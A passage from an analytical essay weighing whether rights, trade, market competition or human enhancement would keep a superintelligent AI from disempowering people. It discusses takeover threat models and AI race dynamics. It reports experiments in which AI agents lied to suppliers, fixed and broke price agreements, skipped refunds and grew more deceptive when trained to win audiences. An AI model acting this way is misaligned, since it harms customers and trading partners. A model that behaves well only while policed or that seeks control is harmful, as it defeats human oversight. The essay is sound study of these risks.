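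Salib and Goldstein think this middle group could include AIs well beyond human ability, depending on what limits them. They imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of computer chips, it could hire people, who do not run on chips, to maintain its machines and use every chip for mathematics. If it is short of energy, hiring people would be wasteful, because it could do the same work with less energy than they need to live. It would then do better to take the power supply and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would invent a way out of an energy shortage, such as fusion reactors, but it might also invent a way to do without people.

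An AI can also trade for things people already own, like the zinc in Thompson's model. That gives it a reason to keep the peace only until it has bought what it wants.

As AI grows more powerful, the terms of peace get worse for people. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that each side has a 50% chance of winning and that destroys 20% of all resources. War is worth 40% of the total to each side, so both would prefer a settlement that gives each at least that much. By the same calculation, if a stronger AI has a 99% chance of winning and the war destroys only 1% of resources, fighting is worth 98% of the total to the AI, and people could hope for at most about 2%. They could make war less attractive to the AI by threatening to destroy what it wants, as retreating armies have burned their own crops, but an AI that struck quickly enough would leave them no time to carry out the threat.

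Rights might even help an AI reach that position, because it could save its earnings, buy computing power and attack once it no longer needed anyone. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI dangerous enough for this to matter would have attacked anyway without the rights, so the worst result is a delay. Their reply holds only if their first table is right. If people could have kept the AI under control in some other way, the rights would have made matters worse.

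To reduce this risk, they would attach duties to the rights. An AI would not be allowed to improve itself without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. It would have to report what it used its computing power for, and it would have no general right to privacy or to copy itself. The penalties would depend on how much power the AI gained from an offence, not on how much harm the offence had done so far. These rules may well be sensible, but enforcing them would require people to detect violations by an AI that was better than them at almost everything.

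### Peaceful trade that leaves people powerless

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever attacked anyone or broke a contract. They point out that companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they can't function without them. Employers need workers, who can strike or leave. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. People also steer these institutions directly by voting and choosing what to buy, but those choices matter partly because of everything else people contribute.

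If AIs did the work, fought the wars and produced the culture, institutions could neglect people without harming themselves. Nobody would need to plan this. A company that kept humans in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that did not, and a government would have reason to favour the industries that paid most of its taxes. If people lost influence in one area, they would lose it in others, because those who control the wealth can use it to influence laws and opinions. *Intelligence Curse* describes how this might start inside companies, which would stop hiring junior staff and then lay off workers from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards.

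Countries with large oil revenues are a partial precedent. Some of their governments can fund themselves without taxing many citizens, and have ruled with little regard for what those citizens want. But Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. That suggests people could keep their influence if they secured it early enough.

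One good reply to Kulveit and his colleagues is that people would have AIs too. Someone with a good lawyer doesn't need to understand the law as well as the other side does, and someone with a loyal and highly capable AI could use it to follow politics, check contracts and notice when an institution was starting to act against their interests. This reply is strong if the AIs are loyal, but loyalty is part of what alignment training is supposed to achieve, so it can't be assumed when nobody has made a special effort to produce it. People without money might also have weaker AIs than the companies they dealt with.

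People can also lose relative power while getting richer. If the economy grew a thousandfold while people's share of it fell from 100% to 1%, they would be ten times as rich. Hanson's retired humans would be content with that, but they couldn't defend their 1% if someone more powerful found a use for it.

Salib and Goldstein give an example of people who keep their property despite having little political power. American courts enforce contracts for foreign companies and for immigrants who can't vote, and governments seldom tax these groups so heavily that their rights become worthless, because that would end profitable trade. This protection would weaken as people ran out of things to sell.

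Voters could also act while employers and governments still needed them. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the roboticist Hans Moravec thought more efficient robots would squeeze humans out of existence unless governments intervened. He proposed taxes, which he thought could support people for a long time. A tax to help the unemployed would be ordinary social policy, so it might pass even if nobody was worried about dangerous AI. But it would have to last long after the voters who passed it had lost their bargaining power, and a government funded by revenue from AI could abolish it without losing any workers or taxpayers it depended on.

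## The claim that competition between AI companies would select for benevolence

Taxes and courts deal with AIs that companies have already built, but competition could act earlier, by influencing which AIs they build. If customers avoid products that hurt them, companies with harmful AIs will lose business to companies with harmless ones, and the AIs that stay on the market will be the ones that treat people well. This process would not require anyone to plan it or even to worry about superintelligence.

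Transpolitica's *No easy solutions* illustrates the argument with two robot makers before rejecting it. One company's robots occasionally harm people and the other's never do. Buyers prefer the harmless robots, so the company that makes them grows and its rival goes bankrupt. Courts can speed this up by making the careless company pay damages, and insurers can do so by charging it higher premiums.

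How fast competition selects for safer AI companies depends on how much buyers care about safety. Suppose two companies start with equal sales, and the ratio of the safer company's sales to its rival's grows by 10% every year. After t years the safer company sells 1.1ᵗ times as much, so it needs about 48 years to reach 99% of the market. If the ratio doubles every year, it needs less than seven. Careless companies can also copy a successful rival, in which case bad products disappear sooner than the companies that made them. But AI companies release new models every few months, and slow selection might not finish before one of them builds a superintelligence.

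### Kurzweil and Andreessen on the free market

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made an early version of the claim in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He thinks AI is most likely to take on widely shared human values in an open free market, where each small advance succeeds only if buyers accept it. He argues that secret government programmes would push other developers underground, making dangerous uses of AI more likely to dominate. He also expects AI to become part of people's bodies and brains, so that it "will reflect our values because it will be us".

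Kurzweil's best precedent is the response to computer viruses. Governments left the software industry almost unregulated, and defences still kept up with new viruses through many small, uncoordinated responses. He contrasts this with medicine, where he thinks regulation slows the development of defences. The precedent is a good one for harms that people can recover from, because they can improve their defences after each attack, but they might not survive a superintelligence taking control.

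He acknowledges that there will be "no absolute protection" against AI of human level or above, and that his strategy of encouraging good values in society is "certainly not foolproof". He rejects purely technical safeguards because, he argues, a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures devised by a lesser one. The same argument counts against relying on customers to choose benevolent AI, since a superintelligence could presumably find a way around their judgement too.

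Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, asked which of "us" the AI would reflect, and expected it to be the wealthy and powerful at first. He added that people also build and control nuclear weapons, but few would want an open market in them. Kurzweil had just co-written a newspaper article against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Hibbard's comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't fit most AI products, but it does fit a superintelligence if a single mistake with one could be irreversible.

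In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argues that big AI companies should be free to build as fast and aggressively as they can, as long as they can't get governments to protect them from competitors. According to Fortune (2023), he expects greed to make companies sell AI to as many people as possible, so that something only the rich can afford at first ends up available to everyone. This argument is about who will have AI, and a product can become widely available without being good for people, as cigarettes did. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* mentions that Andreessen also wants governments and companies to manage the risks together, so he does not leave everything to the market.

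### What works for toasters

For competition to produce a benevolent superintelligence, four things must be true:

- Buyers can see the harm an AI does.
- The harm falls on the buyer, or the seller has to pay for it.
- People survive the failures and can correct them.
- An AI that behaves well while it is weak will still behave well once it is powerful.

Competition makes toasters safer because buyers can see when they fail. If one catches fire, the owner notices, complains and perhaps sues, and the company fixes the next model. Buyers don't have to predict how a toaster would behave if it gained power, as they would with a superintelligent AI.

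Buyers already can't always tell whether an AI product is benevolent, and they aren't always the ones it harms. Transpolitica points out that a robot with a long record of kindness could malfunction in a situation it had never met, so its record would mislead buyers. A less reliable robot could also keep some of the market by being cheaper. Many harmful products sell well because the people they harm are not the ones buying them. For example, companies buy software to spy on people or manipulate them, and armies buy weapons.

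The law can correct some of this by making sellers compensate outsiders, but a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. If the company that makes the AI is worth $500 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than $5 billion on prevention.

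Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, because the company would have to pay for the risk in advance. Insurers are good at pricing car accidents because they see millions of them and no single crash can ruin an insurer. But they have no past superintelligences to learn from, and the worst losses would bankrupt them too. If the AI seized control, there would be no court to award damages.

Liability does give companies some reason to avoid smaller harms. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company once valued at over $1 billion, was sued over the deaths of underage users, and Futurism reported in October 2026 that it had declared bankruptcy. In December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of a little over $32 million, though a court still has to approve the sale. Investors in similar companies now have a strong reason to ask about child safety. But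 the lawsuits came only after the deaths, they may not have been the main cause of the bankruptcy, and the company says the service will keep running. Markets and courts usually correct a dangerous product after it has done harm, which requires that most people survive the first failures.

The condition about power is the hardest for a market to meet, because customers can choose only between kinds of behaviour. An AI that cares about its users and one that merely acts as if it does are equally good products, so competition favours neither. Gemini 3 Pro's play in Affonso's experiment would have satisfied a customer who never saw the last round. In the rule for comparing mechanisms, competition raises k, the weight an AI gives to harming people, only if AIs that behave well in order to sell also care.

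### Training a model to win customers

Even customers who are free to choose may not choose honesty. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens to a model that learns from its audience's choices. They used two small models with 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for real electronic products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They wrote two versions of each text, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them.

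El and Zou then trained the models to write more like the winning versions. In a second method, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict what the simulated people had thought of each version. Afterwards GPT-4o checked the new messages for problems. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
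|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Across both training methods, the problems became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

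Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 189%, which sounds dramatic but means about three more false posts in every hundred. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell by 29%, even though audiences liked the new posts slightly better. Winning an audience therefore does not always make a model less honest.

El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Dishonesty can explain very little of that, because misrepresentation rose by only 0.32 percentage points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, that would account for only 0.3 of the 6.2 points by which the trained model beat an even split. People mostly seem to have preferred better writing, which happened to contain slightly more falsehood. Oddly, Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful, winning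 50.5% of comparisons against the untrained model.

Buyers did not reward lying much, so a company could probably train the lies out without losing many sales. But the optimists' argument requires buyers to punish lying enough to keep it out, and they did not. The experiment leaves out how real buyers punish dishonesty after the parcel arrives, by returning the watch case and writing an angry review. Such punishment works less well for campaign statements and news posts, since most readers never find out that the death toll was wrong.

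### Businesses run by AI agents

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a longer simulation called Vending-Bench 2. A model gets $500 and a vending machine and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

The results drew press coverage in 2026 because successful models often behaved badly. Claude Opus 4.6 beat every rival while avoiding refunds and coordinating prices, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Opus 5 later set a record of $11,182 when running its business alone. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented bids from other suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Dagens's *An AI was put in charge of a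 simple vending machine* reports that in the Arena, Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements with its competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the Chinese model Kimi K3.

In September, Andon Labs tested three newer models, which did not fix prices with each other but all deceived their suppliers. It describes them in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Average final balance when running alone | How it deceived suppliers |
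|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms |

Models that behave worse don't consistently earn more, as they would if success depended on dishonesty. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing in five Arena games, yet it finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to fix prices in those games. Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less, which seemed to suggest that dishonesty helps. But most of the failures that Andon Labs lists in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) were due to incompetence. The model left its machine mostly empty, priced its drinks too high and in one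 run sent over $9,000 to a supplier for an overpriced membership.

A larger study supports the same conclusion. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between 13 models in 20 Arena games. It classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning that they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices. The models' instructions told them to run a profitable business and neither encouraged nor discouraged deception. How much money a model made when running alone did not predict how often it sent misaligned emails. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate connection, but if there is none, competition will not make AIs more honest, because honest models will be no more likely to survive than dishonest ones.

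Bad conduct also seemed to spread. A model that had received a misaligned email had 1.65 times the usual odds of replying with one, which would raise the average rate of 12.6% to about 19%. Running low on stock was associated with a similar increase in the odds. Li and colleagues do not claim that either of these caused the misconduct, but a market does not steadily improve behaviour if struggling businesses respond to lies by lying themselves.

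An honest trading partner can still stop a fraud. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulation by Sakana AI and KPMG AZSA, six AI agents ran a coffee supply chain for 90 days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra earned by far the most. Under pressure to meet performance targets, Astra devised circular trades, which make revenue or income look higher than it is, but Sonnet refused to take part. Sonnet's refusal is encouraging, but the market rewarded both models, so it wasn't selecting the honest one over the other.

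It also matters who chooses the AI. A business that buys an AI agent wants profit, so it will prefer the agent that gets the lowest prices from suppliers, who have no say in the choice. Even customers' interests don't always match good conduct. Before Opus 5 broke its agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15 a drink and then charged $2.14. This was dishonest, but it was better for the tourists buying drinks than if every seller had kept the agreement.

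These simulations are harsher than the market Kurzweil had in mind. They have no courts, and nobody intervened when Opus 5's rivals wrote to the management demanding fines. The models often know they are in a simulation, so they may lie more freely than they would to real people. Adding punishment might improve their conduct without making them benevolent. When Opus 4.8 refused to do something unethical, it seemed to fear the consequences, whereas the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave ethical reasons. Fable 5 would lie and fix prices but would not commit insurance fraud, and Andon Labs speculates that it avoided whatever was easiest to detect. An AI that behaves well only to avoid getting caught would be safe in a well-policed market but dangerous once it was too powerful to police.

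### Price, speed and safety

Companies buying AI have to weigh its price against risks that fall mostly on others. In November 2026 The Record covered a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees about American companies that use Chinese AI models. The report's examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Companies can download these models and run them themselves. The models are cheap, easy to customise and good at their work, but the chairs call them a security risk.

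The companies may think, perhaps correctly, that the warnings are exaggerated, and a security risk does not make a model malevolent. But even companies that believed the warnings would have a reason to buy. Suppose a company saves $1 million by using a model that adds $10 million of expected harm to the country as a whole. If the company bears 5% of that harm, its expected loss is $500,000, which leaves it $500,000 ahead.

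AI companies also compete to be first, and caution takes time. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care, s, between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus s wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, every team gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams hate to lose.

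The case of two teams that know each other's skill is easy to work out. Let the leader be ahead in skill by d. The other team can overtake by choosing a level of care just below s − d. Its AI would then be safe with a probability of nearly s − d, so overtaking is worth nearly that much to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It will stay behind only if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which means s ≤ d/e

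If the leader's level of care exceeds d/e, where d is its lead and e is how much the teams mind losing relative to a disaster, its rival will cut corners and win. With a lead of 0.2 and teams that mind losing as much as they mind a disaster (e = 1), the leader can set its level of care no higher than 0.2 without losing, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.4, the leader can raise its care to 0.5. If e is 0.2 or less, it can be completely careful.

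The teams can know all this and still be unable to stop. With e at 0.4, the leader expects 0.5 and its rival 0.3. If both took full care, the leader would expect 1 and the rival 0.6. But the rival could then reduce its care to just under 0.8, win the race and expect nearly 0.8 instead of 0.6. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that adding teams can increase the danger, whereas in the story of the robot makers, more competition makes products safer. They also find, more surprisingly, that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's abilities.

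In his essay, Andreessen calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. In the model, a developer who believes this has a high e and would naturally respond by building as fast as possible. The developer might be right about China, but if Chinese developers believed the same about their rivals, both sides would have less time for safety.

The model assumes that all safety work slows development, but some doesn't. Training that makes an AI follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product, so companies will do some of it to win customers. The model applies to the remaining safety work, such as months of extra testing that customers never notice. It also assumes a single winner, but a company that expected many rivals to reach the same level soon afterwards would have less reason to rush.

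Anthropic, which presents itself as focused on safety, dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally in February 2026. It explained that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. That may be correct, and it is almost exactly the leader's reasoning in the race model. The decision still damaged Anthropic's reputation. In November, The Next Web reported on a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the dropped commitments. Either Anthropic's explanation is sincere and competition led a company that wanted to be careful to abandon a safety measure, or it is insincere and the company thought that breaking a public promise would hurt it less than falling behind. Neither reading suggests that the market rewards the most cautious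 developer.

### When people are no longer the customers

The story of the robot makers assumes that people's spending determines which companies survive. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, asks what competition would select for if it no longer did. In his thought experiment, engineers can already give AIs the goals they intend, governments interfere with markets as little as possible, and AIs make companies' decisions.

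Companies grow mainly by reinvesting what they earn. Pueyo calculates these retained earnings as

output − wages − payments to owners and lenders − wear and tear − taxes

A company can grow faster by paying people less. Suppose two companies each earn 10% a year on their capital. One pays half of that to its shareholders and grows by 5% a year, while the other keeps everything and grows by 10%. After 50 years, the second is about ten times as large as the first. In the extreme case, the economy would belong to companies that have no human owners and trade with each other. Pueyo thinks this growth would serve no purpose and could harm people and the environment even if no AI disobeyed its instructions.

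The extreme case is unlikely while shareholders can demand dividends and voters can demand taxes, since both groups would have to allow it. Pueyo also assumes that technology has removed nearly every technical limit on what companies can do. But the early steps toward it require much less. If labour's share of income falls as Restrepo predicts, wage earners will have a shrinking share of the money that companies compete for. An AI that won the market by pleasing its biggest customers might then be pleasing other AIs.

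## The claim that enhanced humans would win its support

Some writers expect people to become much more capable through brain implants, better genes or computer copies of their minds. A superintelligence would then have to deal with people it could not easily replace as customers or defeat as opponents, unless they had become part of it.

### Stronger, more useful or part of the machine

One hope is that enhanced people would be strong enough to bargain. The engineer Kevin Warwick, who had electrodes put into a nerve in his arm in 2002, has long argued that people should become cyborgs, part human and part machine, so that machines do not dominate them. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly doubts that people can keep their grasp on the world unless they merge with machines much faster. In the rule for comparing mechanisms, stronger people would lower p, the AI's chance of seizing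 control, but they would have to lower it a lot. In the earlier example, an indifferent AI tried to seize control if p was above 0.6, so reducing p from 0.99 to 0.9 would not stop it.

Enhanced people might also be more useful partners, which would raise B, the value to the AI of continued cooperation. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, said on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024 that talking to a person could seem to an AI like talking to a tree, because people communicate so slowly. A faster connection would make people less tedious to work with. If this raised B from 60 to 70, the AI would seize control only if p was above 0.7.

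The most ambitious version joins people to the AI, so that it would harm itself by harming them. This would raise k, the weight the AI gives to harming people. Kurzweil had this in mind when he wrote that AI would reflect our values because it would be us. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same case in *The Merge* (2017). He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so joining with AI is "probably our best-case scenario". He wants "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else".

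Humans have fought over who should be dominant despite belonging to one species, so merging with AI might not stop such fights either. Altman also uses "merge" loosely. He thinks the merge has already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media determines how they feel. He says it could also take the form of everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. But he describes being badly addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to resist it. Someone in that position is closely connected to a machine whose goals differ from their own. Being connected to a person makes an AI care about them only if its goals depend on how they fare.

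Some people pursue enhancement as a special safety measure. Sotala and Yampolskiy, for example, list merging with machines among the most promising medium-term responses to dangerous AI. But a company that sells implants to paralysed patients is developing an ordinary product. Musk has both motives. He wants to help patients, but Fortune describes that work as his first step towards a device that gives healthy people "superpowers". Because the question here excludes special safety measures, the optimists' claim holds only if ordinary medical and consumer demand produces powerful enhancements in time.

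### What brain implants can do

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and translates it into commands for a machine. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive Neuralink's implant. The journalist Ashlee Vance describes the operation in a LIFE magazine profile that is also called *The Merge*. A surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When Arbaugh thinks about moving a cursor, software recognises the pattern of brain activity and moves the cursor.

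*Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* describes Neuralink's Telepathy product as decoding intended actions, such as selecting a character or clicking. This is more accurate than the product's name, which suggests an exchange of thoughts. The review also notes that most of the available information comes from trial registrations and the company's own posts.

Engineers measure cursor control in bits per second. Choosing correctly between two equally likely targets conveys one bit, and choosing among 1,024 conveys ten. Three patients in a 2017 Stanford study achieved 1.4 to 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. In May 2024 Neuralink (2024) reported that Arbaugh had reached 4.6 in his first research session and later 8.0. The record in October 2026 was 11.32, according to a company announcement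 quoted by the Indian news site ETV Bharat (2026).

Neuralink says this is better than most able-bodied people can do. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives 8 to 10 bits per second as the usual rate with a mouse. But the figure depends on the task. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using a mouse averaged 4.8 to 6.4. The same people managed less than 0.5 with Brainfingers, which needs no surgery. For now, anyone who wants a fast connection needs an operation.

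Progress with speech has been quicker. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) reports that one participant in a Neuralink trial produced 75 words a minute, with 5.8% errors, in the first week of use. At the beginning of the year, the company's best figure was 40 words a minute, which participants typed by imagining finger movements. The company is aiming for 140, about the speed of conversation. This is an enormous gain for people who cannot speak, but would be of little use to those who can.

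Very few people have Neuralink's brain implant. Musk had promised high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January and a little over 30 in November. That month, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let it begin what the company calls the country's first pivotal trial of such an implant. A pivotal trial gathers the main evidence for an application to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the implant is still experimental. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses them, as Dent (2026) also reports in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*. If the number of users doubled every year from 30, it would take 15 years to reach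 a million and 28 to reach everyone alive today.

Investors expect the brain–computer interface industry to grow. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion in funding for 31 companies, including $1.24 billion for Neuralink. Altman co-founded a rival, Merge Labs, which raised $252 million in January 2026 with OpenAI as its largest investor. According to MPost's *OpenAI Leads Seed Investment In Merge Labs To Advance AI-Powered Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2026), Merge Labs wants to connect biological and artificial intelligence through new kinds of interface that carry far more data than existing ones. The company calls itself a research organisation and describes this as a long-term goal, so a product for healthy people may be many years away.

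### Ten bits per second

In October 2026 Musk predicted that within a few years the output of Neuralink's users would "vastly exceed" the fastest human speech or typing (quoted in El Español, *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma*, 2026). He assumes that people think much faster than they can speak or type.

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) cast doubt on this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They estimated how much information people convey when they type, speak, memorise numbers or solve a Rubik's cube. A very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is

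10 characters per second × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The calculation counts only differences that change the result, so hitting a key harder adds nothing because the text stays the same. The tasks use very different skills, yet the rates were all around 10 bits per second. By the same calculation, 75 words a minute is about 6 bits per second, and conversation at 140 words a minute is about 12.

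The senses take in far more. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains how Zheng and Meister arrived at their figure for vision. The eye has about 6 million cones, the cells that respond to colour, and each passes on about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion. A typist copying a page reduces this to the ten bits per second needed to hit the right keys. If most of the reduction takes place inside the brain, a wire that bypasses the fingers will not avoid it. To produce 1,400 words a minute, a person would also have to decide what to say ten times as fast as in conversation.

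*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) separates three quantities that people often call bandwidth: how much neural activity an implant can record, how much of it software can interpret, and how much the user means to express. More electrodes directly increase only the first. Paradromics (2026), another implant company, measured more than 200 bits per second by playing sounds to sheep and using their brain activity to identify what they had heard. This is an impressive result for the device, but it doesn't measure how much a user can intentionally express, because the sheep weren't trying to communicate.

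The estimate does not prove that thought has a speed limit. Jiang points out that all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies, and there could be a faster, unmeasured stream of plans or ideas inside. Some uses also need more than 10 bits per second. Paradromics estimates that coordinating the body's joints takes 465 bits per second, so a better implant could help someone control a robotic arm. And a few bits can matter a great deal, as when a president decides whether to launch a missile. But Musk's argument depends on a fast inner stream, and there is no good evidence for one yet.

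Sending information into the brain has limits too. Serruya (2015), in *As we may think and be*, expected a direct link to be constrained by people's limited attention and difficulty doing several things at once. Jiang argues that nobody could simply upload a skill such as playing the piano, because a pianist's brain activity is specific to that pianist's hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes. He leaves open whether facts might be easier to transfer.

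A bolder design would add an artificial part to the brain. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (2019) suggests that tiny robots in the brain might connect it to outside computers within a few decades. It also discusses predictions that people will have access to a synthetic neocortex, an artificial version of the brain layer that does much of our thinking. If the synthetic neocortex did most of the reasoning, the limit of 10 bits per second might no longer matter. But it would then be an AI, and being part of a person's brain would not ensure that it shared that person's goals.

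### The slow part of the partnership

Even a greatly improved human might delay an AI more than help it. Suppose that on some project 5% of the work has to go through a person, while an AI does the other 95% a thousand times as fast as a person could. The whole project then goes

1 / (0.05 + 0.95/1000) ≈ 20

times as fast as it would with people alone. An enhancement that doubled the person's speed would raise this to about 39. If the AI did everything itself, the figure would be 1,000. Improving the person helps, but replacing the person helps much more, and the AI's incentive to do so grows as it gets faster.

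Neuralink's experiments suggest how work might be divided between enhanced humans and AI. A participant with ALS can now think "Hey, Neuralink" and describe a task, and Musk's AI, Grok, takes control of the computer and does it. This gives the person a great deal of freedom. But Grok does nearly all the work, and the person would be no harder to replace than someone who typed the same request.

A good reply is that the person supplies the purpose, and their 5% of the work may include all the decisions about what is worth doing. An owner who spends an hour a week running a company is not a bottleneck that needs removing. That holds for an AI that wants to carry out the person's wishes, but an AI with its own purposes doesn't need the person's. The reply therefore assumes that the AI already cares what people want, which merging was supposed to bring about.

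An implant could also weaken a person's bargaining position with an AI. Jiang expects better implants to detect words a person is considering but has not chosen, movements they are about to make and emotions they have not reported. With access to those signals, a superintelligence would know what terms the person would accept before they spoke. If the implant could also stimulate the brain, the AI might change what the person wanted. Encryption and strict limits on what data leaves the implant could reduce these dangers, but they would have to withstand an AI far better at finding security flaws than the people who designed them.

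### Selected embryos and copied brains

Genetic enhancement works on the brain itself. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score is

gain = E × s

where s is the standard deviation of the predicted scores among a couple's embryos, and E is how many standard deviations the best of them is likely to be above the average. For ten embryos E is about 1.54, and for a hundred it is only about 2.5, so testing ever more embryos soon brings little extra.

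Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014) assumed that genetic tests would eventually be able to predict differences in IQ among a couple's embryos, with a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then add about 11.5 points. Real predictions are much less accurate. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 points with the technology of the time. In 2024 The Guardian reported that a company called Heliospect Genomics was advertising gains of more than six points and charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos.

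If scientists could make eggs and sperm from an embryo's cells, they could select embryos over several generations without waiting for anyone to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom thought five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might add as much as 65 IQ points. Directly editing the relevant genes might achieve something similar, but it would mean safely changing hundreds of variants, and researchers are often unsure which ones cause the difference. Children like these could become some of the most capable scientists in history, but they would still have human brains, and a superintelligence is by definition far more capable than the best humans.

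Whole brain emulation could remove that limit. Researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to record its cells and connections, then run a computer model that behaves as the brain would. If this worked, an emulated person could be copied like any other program and, on a fast enough computer, could experience a thousand years in one year. No other form of enhancement would give people the main advantages of an AI.

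Copying a human brain is also the furthest from working. In 2024 a large consortium published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, over 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram is also not enough, because it does not show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience. Researchers had mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm by 1986 and then spent decades trying to reproduce its behaviour from the map. Research on copying human brains might also help someone build a new kind of AI before any person has been copied.

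### How fast each is improving

AI has been improving much faster than people have. ARC-AGI-2 uses visual puzzles to test whether a model can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. When François Chollet and colleagues introduced it in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026 the organisation behind the test reported a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Over a longer period, from May 2024 to October 2026, Neuralink's record for controlling a cursor with a brain implant rose by 42%. That gain came from improving the implant rather than anyone's ability to think.

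These numbers measure different things, and a model can improve quickly on one test without becoming generally more intelligent at the same rate. But genetic enhancement is slow on any measure. A child conceived in December 2026 will turn 20 in 2047. The AI researchers in the survey that Thompson cites gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by that year.

In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky compared the brain to a bird to explain why machines might overtake improved humans. Building a jumbo jet is difficult, but it is easier than enlarging a bird until it can carry hundreds of passengers, while keeping it alive at every stage. The brain did not evolve to be upgraded, whereas engineers can discard an AI's whole design and start again.

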